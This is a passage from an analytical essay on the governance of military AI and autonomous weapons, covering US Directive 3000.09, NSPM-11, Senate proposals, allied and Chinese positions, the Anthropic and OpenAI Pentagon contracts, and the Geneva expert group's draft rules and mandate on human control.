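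Autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar group of three senior officials before fielding. If the algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. Some systems are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming objects. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal one.

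Everyone who approves, waives or checks anything under these rules works for the same department. Outsiders learn little about the results. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that months of questions about how the department was carrying out the new reviews produced little information.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven, which doesn't launch anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this distinction is out of date, and that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the rules on testing and explainability would apply to such software. It probably still wouldn't need senior review as long as an operator selected each target, because semi-autonomous systems are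 exempt.

### An overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster adoption. The instruction doesn't mention human judgement. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is a weak standard for a weapon, since someone could take corrective action after the strike.

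A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His office published six questions for the Pentagon to answer by 26 June, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and recommended tighter definitions. No new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

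The same memorandum rescinded a Biden-era memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The prohibition lasted less than two years, though other American policies still support human control over nuclear launches.

The Pentagon has also changed its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026. The revision anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.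 A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is compatible with the revision, which describes AI initiating actions only as a future development. The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check what else has changed.

### What Congress has done

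So far, Congress has mainly passed reporting requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and the following year's act requires annual reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. These laws help legislators notice if the Pentagon removes a safeguard, but don't stop it from doing so.

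According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and spell out some of what this involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and would need adequate monitoring data to do so. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

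With such records, the military could trace what part software played in a strike like the one that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The checking looks less secure because the bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the administration had just cut by two-thirds.

The committee's Republican majority accepted most of this text from a Democratic bill, so the idea of legislating has some support in both parties. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that the final act had not been settled. One provision that was only in the Senate's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous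 Warfare Command*, describes a Pentagon memo of 30 November that aims to have such a command working by October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

### A missing check when the Pentagon buys software

A requirement for human judgement has to reach the people who buy and build systems. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether it does under the Software Acquisition Pathway, the procedure that the Pentagon requires for most software-heavy programmes. Lugo and Davis invented a programme called Targeting AI, which would combine images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They traced it through the planning documents and decisions that the pathway requires, then did the same with ordinary software that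 plans fuel-efficient flights, for comparison.

They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. For Targeting AI, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and only because of supplementary guidance that a programme office has to find for itself. The guidance was partial on data, on cybersecurity and traceability, on managing the system after fielding, and on human oversight.

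The Pentagon has many principles on accountability, override and disengagement, but Lugo and Davis found that the pathway's core instruction contains no fixed mechanism to verify that meaningful human oversight is technically enabled before a programme moves from planning to development. The instruction requires no oversight plan or specific review, so whether anyone checks depends on the programme office. A flight planner can manage without such a check because its users can compare the route with known figures for fuel, weight and weather, but users of targeting software have to recognise when a probabilistic recommendation falls outside the conditions the system was built for.

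The study shows a gap in the written rules, but it doesn't show that any real programme went ahead without oversight. Both programmes were fictional, the analysis stopped at the planning phase, and only one of the two researchers assigned the ratings. Still, the study concerns the kind of software that the directive probably doesn't cover. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate AI track within the pathway, with oversight as a mandatory part of the planning documents.

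Adding such a requirement wouldn't be hard administratively. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language to enforce the administration's unrelated rules on "ideological neutrality" in language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that compliance is mandatory and that buyers must get enough information from a supplier to judge whether its model complies. A similar template could require evidence that an operator can see why software proposed a target and can reject that target.

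### Britain, NATO and China

British policy has changed considerably since a 2011 doctrine note found no legal objection to an aircraft firing without human approval. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence declared that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits set in advance, so the policy allows some weapons that find their own targets. An internal directive of November 2024 tells the ministry's staff how to apply its AI principles and makes named senior officers in each part of defence responsible for doing so, although the ministry can rewrite the directive.

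NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One requires clear human responsibility, and another requires systems to be appropriately understandable and transparent. A NATO review board advises on how to apply the principles. But each ally remains in charge of its own forces, and the principles don't specify what a person must do before an attack. They did not prevent NATO from buying its own version of Maven in 2025.

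China's published texts are diplomatic papers, which may differ from the orders its armed forces follow. In 2021 it called on states to keep weapons under human control. A working paper for the Geneva talks the following year distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it described as lethal, operating without human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, very few weapons will meet the definition, and adding an off switch would be enough to exclude one. China has not published a domestic rule comparable to the American directive, which makes it difficult to compare what the two militaries do and gives American officials an argument against accepting stricter limits.

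### Promises between governments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan and Ukraine, but China, Russia, India and Iran have not.

Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce automation bias. A state's defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. States should also test systems throughout their life, be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways, and have senior officials oversee the applications with the most serious consequences. Military use of AI should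 take place within a responsible human chain of command and control, but the declaration doesn't require a person to decide on each attack. The February version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this.

If some of the staff behind the Minab strike expected Maven to catch stale records, their training fell short of what the United States had promised. But the declaration does not establish a body to hear a complaint about this, or require publication of the facts that would support one.

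Support for such promises has fallen since 2024. At that year's summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan of action. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing, training, and sharing information about national oversight where security permits. Britain, France and Germany signed, while the United States and China declined. The document was not legally binding, so fear of new legal obligations can't fully explain their refusal.

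| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change or waive it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | The department, whose deputy secretary can waive senior review | The department, with reports to Congress |
| British policy and 2024 directive | The Ministry of Defence | The ministry | The ministry |
| NATO principles | Allies, politically | The allies | Each ally, with advice from a NATO board |
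| Chinese papers | Nobody in law | The Chinese government | No known body |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Endorsing states, politically | Each state for itself | Each state |

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Suppliers can also impose limits by refusing to sell software for certain uses. Anthropic tried this with its Claude models, which the American military was already using on classified networks. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

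Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but he said today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Unlike most treaty advocates, he would permit such weapons once they worked well enough.

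The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said that a company should not dictate operational decisions. Neither side claimed to want the disputed uses, so the disagreement was mostly over who should have the power to rule them out. The Pentagon's point that elected governments should make such decisions is reasonable, but it would be stronger if American law clearly settled the question of autonomous weapons.

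When Hegseth's deadline passed on 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links the designation to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. Anthropic sued in March, in a federal court in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March the judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April the appeals court declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. By October Anthropic was asking the full appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA. Litigants usually request this after losing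 before a panel of judges, so the designation had probably survived until then.

These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They don't determine whether a person must decide on an attack.

### Limits of a red line

Anthropic's exception covered only weapons that attack without human involvement. It allowed Claude to propose targets for a person to approve, as it was reportedly doing inside Maven at the start of the war with Iran. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that drawing the line there implies that a human approver is the central safeguard, even though approval may be only nominal.

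Villar distinguishes human control, by which she means the ability to intervene, from human judgement, which means working out whether a particular attack is lawful in its circumstances. An operator can have control without exercising judgement. Software that proposes a target has already selected certain features as relevant and combined them into a profile, and these may not be the features that matter in law. Villar does not object to software that presents information and leaves people to work out who is a lawful target. She thinks systems that produce the targets seem more legitimate to the public because a person approves those targets.

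She overstates the case when she says that such software prevents operators from understanding the context. An officer with an hour and a separate drone feed can investigate a target that the software proposes as thoroughly as one that an analyst found. Presenting information is also hard to separate from recommending targets, because any program that sorts thousands of reports determines which ones an officer sees first. Neither objection refutes her main claim, which also applies to contracts. A contract that requires only a person's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone assesses the target.

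### What OpenAI's clause adds

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline and published part of the text. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09 by its January 2023 date and repeats its requirement for rigorous testing.

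The clause looks similar to Anthropic's exception, but it applies only if a law or policy requires human control. The directive requires weapon designs to allow appropriate human judgement, and it permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review. American officials have said for years that requiring such judgement is different from requiring human control. The Pentagon could therefore argue that no existing rule triggers the clause for an approved weapon.

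If a clause of this kind refers to whatever policy is in force at the time, the Pentagon can loosen the contract by rewriting its own directive, and the supplier gains very little. OpenAI says its contract instead refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so that later changes won't lower the standard. This is useful because if a new directive abolished senior review, OpenAI could argue that the old testing requirements still applied to its models. But fixing the terms to the 2023 directive also preserves that directive's vague central phrase and its exemptions.

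Suppose the Pentagon wants to send out drones next year that choose their own targets when the enemy jams their radio links. A contract tied to current policy would allow this if the new directive did. A contract tied to the 2023 text would probably allow it too, after testing and senior approval. Anthropic's exception would have ruled it out, whatever the Pentagon's policy. Tying a contract to existing rules can protect a supplier from sudden policy changes, but it doesn't add requirements that those rules lack.

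OpenAI also pointed to practical safeguards. It provides its models only through the cloud, keeps control of its own safety software and involves staff with security clearances. Cloud-only models are poorly suited to a drone that has lost its link, so this safeguard may restrict autonomous weapons more effectively than the wording does. It does much less to restrict targeting software used in a headquarters with a good connection.

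Trump's June memorandum may weaken the company's control over those safeguards. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that blocks a request to rank targets might count as degrading the system. Where the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that discovered a breach could still complain or sue, but it might no longer be able to switch the model off in the meantime.

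A contract is enforceable, unlike a political declaration, but only by the parties to it. The relatives of someone killed in an attack generally can't sue over the Pentagon's breach of a contract with a software company, and they are unlikely to see the contract. Each contract also covers only one company's products. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. One supplier's condition therefore restrains the military only if competing suppliers insist on it too, or if their models can't do the same work.

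## The draft international rules on human control

Unlike a supplier's contract, a treaty would bind every state that joined it, whichever company made the software. From 2024 to 2026 the Geneva expert group worked on what such a treaty might contain. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could still draft together. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the results in a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

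### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set its target parameters, so the description includes a munition that searches for a chosen type of radar.

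Most of the draft's prohibitions repeat existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with IHL, and may not direct them at civilians. A more substantive prohibition forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. That would probably rule out sending a radar-hunting munition over a town for nine hours, because its user can't know who will be beside the radar it finds.

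On human control, the draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then says that states "should" ensure such control through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethical considerations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
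- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

"Is needed" describes a condition without making anyone responsible for meeting it, and "should" recommends action to states without requiring it. A lawyer could still derive an obligation from the draft, because another paragraph allows the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with IHL. If the weapons can't be used in compliance with IHL without human control, using them without it is unlawful, and "should" applies only to the choice of measures. A government that opposes new duties would answer that the drafters would have written "must" if they had meant to create an obligation. They used "must" for investigating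 incidents and for holding individuals accountable.

Some of the measures are also weaker than they look. A munition that destroys itself after three hours satisfies the fourth even if nobody can call it off before then, although human control as defined here includes being able to stop an attack. The third would count against a weapon that behaved like Hepworth and colleagues' fictional ambulance, which exceeded its commander's limit on detours by two percentage points when its message didn't get through. But its makers could say that such a small excess wasn't significant.

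The draft provides for a fair amount of internal transparency. States should use realistic testing, and training for operators and the chain of command, to make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. They should also provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". This is close to what the legal experts at SIPRI's workshop thought users had to know. The draft contains little on external transparency. It encourages states to exchange practices on weapons reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and requires "internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations. If an autonomous weapon had hit the school in Minab, the draft would not have obliged the Pentagon to publish its findings.

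### What changed by September 2026

In den Bosch summarised the adopted report a week later at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That record is an automatic transcript with no official status. At one point it gives the report's central phrase as "controlling human judgment", and a few words later as "control and human judgment", which is evidently what he said. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final negotiations removed. On these accounts, and on statements that delegations made in the last two days, the main changes were:

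| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that "can" identify, select and engage targets | Those "capable of" it, whatever their purpose |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" | Control and human judgement are required for compliance |
| Relevant law | International law, "in particular IHL" | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
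| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon can't comply with IHL | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Deleted |
| Design and development | States "must" take the rules into account | References deleted |
| Capabilities, limits and effects | States should ensure that people understand them | Use and effects "can be understood" |
| Weapons reviews | "Should" | "Must", which Türkiye reads as each state's existing duty |

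On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and left the subject to future negotiations. He explains in the automatic transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked watering down obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address irresponsible transfers. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), but the adopted text no longer deals with the trade that would supply them.

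In den Bosch's dilemma applies to much of the report. Where the law already imposes a duty, writing "should" may weaken it, but states that don't recognise the duty will resist "must". The wording on weapons reviews changed in the other direction, from "should" to "must". Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, accepted "must" on the understanding that each state would carry out reviews according to its own obligations. On that understanding, the word adds no duty for a state that doesn't already recognise one.

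Explainability, predictability, reliability and traceability are the terms most relevant to transparency, and they were added to the draft and removed within a year. The December draft mentions none of them. By 1 September the text had provisions on all four, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, urged delegates to keep. Some delegations did not accept the terms in one paragraph as agreed concepts in IHL, and In den Bosch tried to save the paragraph by explaining what the terms required in that context. These were probably the same four terms. None of the four is in the adopted report. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

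The objection has some merit for explainability, which can mean anything from a readable scoring system to a language model's explanation of its own behaviour. An operator may also need error rates more than reasons. Dropping the other three is harder to defend. The prohibition in the December draft would require users to anticipate a weapon's effects, which they can't do unless its behaviour is reasonably predictable. And without traceability, a military can respond to questions about a death by saying that it has no way of knowing, as Central Command did when asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

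The duty to understand also became weaker. In den Bosch said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would require only that it be possible. He has a point, since no government can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon. But the new wording seems to be satisfied if engineers can understand the weapon, even when the person who launches it does not. Requiring a state to train and test its operators would have been a practical compromise.

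Human Rights Watch had also asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the phrase "control and human judgment", it applies only to "judgment". Someone reading the phrase narrowly could argue that a programmed boundary counts as control. Human Rights Watch takes the report to affirm human control, which is the more natural reading. The word order may still suit the United States, whose officials have long preferred "human judgment" to "human control".

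The narrower reference to law matters mostly outside battle. In den Bosch's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider than IHL, but neither term covers ordinary policing. Nine months earlier, the UN General Assembly had affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons.

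### Which weapons the text covers

Most weapons treaties begin by defining the weapon. Defining an autonomous weapon is harder, as Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains, because the term covers any weapon with certain capabilities rather than a particular object like a landmine. Some delegations wanted the text to depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. In den Bosch told delegates on 4 September that the group had considered these proposals and not adopted them, according to the United Nations transcript. The text depends instead on what a system can do. Otherwise a state could avoid the rules by describing a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft whose ability to attack whatever it finds is incidental.

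He also recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. The phrase does not include a category from which the weapon chooses targets, so the text still covers weapons that make such choices. For example, an officer who designates six trucks parked at a crossroads has chosen a specific group, but one who tells a drone to attack any military truck in the valley has not.

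By this test, the draft text covers a Patriot battery, because in automatic mode it can classify an aircraft and fire without its crew. It doesn't cover a Ukrainian drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot picked. The Saker Scout is a harder case. If its manufacturer's claims are true, it can find and attack targets alone, but a pilot may choose the target on a particular flight. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability suggests that the rules would apply to the drone whenever anyone used it, but the sentence about specific targets may exclude that flight.

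The group argued for two years about whether the word "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage", and at one point removed the word, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*. The article regards the ability to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition, and calls it striking that the meaning of "select" has received so little attention. If software picks a building from intelligence reports and sends the coordinates straight to a missile, the two together have selected a target, though the missile alone has not. The drafts cover such "functionally integrated" combinations. If an officer has to click "approve" before the coordinates go out, the combination probably falls outside the text, even if the officer takes only 20 seconds to do so.

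### Software that proposes targets

The draft rules therefore do not cover Maven, the Gospel or Lavender, as their users describe them. These systems inform a decision that a person makes, which is why the Lieber Institute article distinguishes them from autonomous weapons. Under the December draft, states are to reduce automation bias in the use of autonomous weapons, which makes sense for the crew of a Patriot battery. Officers who approve a list of proposed targets are at least as exposed to this bias, so it is odd that the draft does not address them.

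The campaign group Article 36 wants separate rules for AI targeting software. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes with Albane Guyot, calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. The group wants those rules to prevent the systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. States would have to make the systems traceable and disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm they cause. People would have a right to keep their personal data out of the systems, and companies would have to protect that right.

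Moyes and Guyot argue that biased data can produce biased targets, and that such software encourages armed forces to watch and label whole populations. Some states say the software could help protect civilians, but Moyes and Guyot call such benefits imagined and say it has so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation. This last claim matches the officials' account of the opening days in Iran and the Israeli officers' account of Gaza, although neither army has published the figures that would confirm it.

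The demand for disclosure is the most practical part. A state could report that it uses software to propose targets without revealing how the software works. "Primary basis" would be much harder to apply, because an officer who glances at a drone feed before approving a recommendation could call the feed the primary basis. Requiring a minimum standard of independent evidence for each target would make this harder to do. The halt seems unlikely for now, because the states that use such software most would have to give up the speed they bought it for. It could still allow software that compares an existing target file with newer images, a check that might have helped at Minab.

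Human Rights Watch has criticised Israel's targeting software, but its proposals to the expert group concern autonomous weapons. It wanted the text to refer to human rights law and to prohibit weapons that target people, but was willing to leave both to later negotiations. Neither proposal would cover a strike in which software suggested a name and a person approved it.

### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

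Most advocates of a treaty want it to have two parts. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. The second would limit the targets, place and duration of use for all other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision. The ICRC proposes this structure, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, proposes a similar one whose first part covers weapons that humans can't meaningfully control. Switzerland told the expert group that it would judge the text partly by whether it kept the "two-tier approach".

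The September report keeps the structure, but its prohibitions mostly cover what international humanitarian law already forbids. A rule against weapons that can't be used lawfully doesn't help when two governments disagree about what is lawful. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply, because inspectors, buyers and engineers can see whether a weapon is built to recognise human beings.

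That ban was one of the two additions the ICRC proposed in August, along with the limit to military objectives by nature. It would apply to weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". A munition that recognises tanks could still be lawful even though it kills the crew, because it targets the tank rather than the people inside. The ICRC (2026) also set out why states should keep the elements already in the draft, which it considered a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027.

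The second addition would have restored a limit that states had already considered. In a March 2025 statement, Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed a clause in the draft that restricted use to military objectives by nature. By December the clause said "military objects", which is vaguer and could include a bus while soldiers are riding in it. Stop Killer Robots argued for the stricter wording on the grounds that it is immensely harder for a machine to recognise a lawful human target than a tank or a munitions store.

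If Wood is right that a small autonomous armed drone could kill fewer civilians than a guided bomb in an attack on a city command centre, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would increase civilian deaths in that attack by prohibiting the drone but allowing the bomb. But Wood's figures are invented, and the commander in his example might be able to use the same drone with a pilot who picks each target. The ban would increase civilian deaths only where jamming or a shortage of pilots ruled this out, which is also where armed forces most want autonomy. Advocates of the ban therefore need the moral argument that machines should not select people to kill, as well as the technical argument about recognition.

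### Who wants a treaty

Before the last session, 66 of the convention's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). By the end of the session, 70 parties and six states outside the convention had said so, for a total of 76.

At the preparatory meeting in September, the delegate of Austria, one of the most insistent states, said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. He said the adopted text fell well below Austria's expectations and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. He still wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations, because another mandate for discussion wouldn't settle what the last one had left open. Brazil described the text of 3 September as a "landing zone"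 and said that diluting it further would be untenable.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said that international law already applies fully, and that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm. He called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. A missile defence battery and a drone that hunts tanks do need different kinds of supervision, but the words "context-appropriate" in the December draft already allowed for that. If each state also decides what control means, other states cannot say that it is missing.

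Türkiye joined the consensus with many reservations. Its delegate said that the report creates no new obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. The delegate also said that these references don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one.

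The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in November, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that both countries, like other leading developers of such weapons, want fewer restrictions. The US position is consistent with its refusal in February to sign even the non-binding document in A Coruña.

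Britain and China were more guarded. Britain "warmly" welcomed the report in September and called the convention "uniquely suited" to the subject. It asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and didn't say whether the result should be binding. China said it "supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Both positions are compatible with a treaty or with several more years of talks.

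Some governments may have accepted the text because it was not a treaty. France reminded colleagues on 3 September that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal's delegate said the group was neither codifying nor developing law, and that this gave everyone more flexibility. If negotiators later turn the same sentences into obligations, states that accepted the word "must" in September may well object to it.

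### The November mandate and the consensus rule

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. Anews reported that the ICRC put support at 163 states, which is about 84 per cent of the members and more than twice the number that had said they were ready to negotiate on the Geneva text. Such a resolution expresses the political will of a majority, but it can't bind the parties to the convention.

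Those parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference; they hold a review conference every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked in a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

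Early on 21 November the conference settled on the word "elaborate". Thöni described this as a decision "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni said the work is meant to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

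| | Mandate for 2024–2026 | Mandate from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Formulate" | "Elaborate" |
| Product | A set of elements of an instrument | An instrument |
| Legal nature | Not to be prejudged | The group is to recommend it |

This is some progress, because the group now has to produce a whole instrument and address its legal force. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, but the new timetable runs to 2028.

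Under the consensus rule, any one party can block a new protocol, the expert group's recommendations, or the mandate the parties give the group. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) predicted in August that states opposed to a treaty might agree to renew the group's mandate as long as it fell short of negotiating a binding instrument, which is what happened. The article adds that these states could accept a negotiating mandate and still block the protocol at the end. They have a reason to keep the talks in this convention, since rules negotiated elsewhere might restrict weapons they want to keep using.

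The word "negotiate" would therefore have given advocates a clearer aim but no guarantee of achieving it. The rule also has an advantage, as In den Bosch pointed out in September, because it keeps states with different security interests and technologies working on the same text. The September report carries more weight because Russia and the United States accepted it, but they first removed much of what would have constrained them. The same states can take part until 2028, agree to most of the instrument's paragraphs, and then refuse to make it binding.

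## What binding rules would add

The expert group has until 2028 to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. A single invented attack shows what depends on that choice.

Suppose an army sends an autonomous loitering munition to hunt for military trucks on a road outside a town. Its makers tested it on flights of up to 20 minutes, but the officer in charge sets it to search for six hours, and nobody considers what else might use the road. After four hours it mistakes a bakery's lorry for an army truck and kills four people. A rule that may or may not be in force would require a person, before activating such a weapon, to assess every strike it could make and to limit where and for how long it operates so that the assessment stays valid.

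### One strike under three regimes

Under disclosure alone, the government has promised to publish incident reports but hasn't accepted the rule. The victims' families and other states read about the six-hour setting and learn that nobody assessed the road. They can argue that the army failed to take feasible precautions. The government can reply, as Jensen might, that the law regulates results, that the software had a low error rate, and that nobody could have foreseen this mistake. It may still apologise and pay compensation. If the criticism becomes embarrassing, it can stop publishing reports.

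With a binding rule but no disclosure, the breach is clear to the few people who know the facts. A legal adviser can cite the rule before the launch and refuse to approve a six-hour search. Afterwards the army can discipline the officer, or prosecutors can bring charges if domestic law makes the breach a crime. Much compliance with the law of war works this way, through manuals, training and advisers whom the public never sees. But if senior officers want to bury the case, the families have only a wrecked lorry and some fragments, which don't show that the munition had no pilot.

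With both transparency and binding rules, outsiders know what happened and can name the duty that the officer broke. The officer can no longer use the excuse that the mistake was unforeseeable, because the breach was complete when the munition was launched. It would have been a breach even if the munition had hit nothing.

| Regime | Who learns of it | Standard breached | What can follow |
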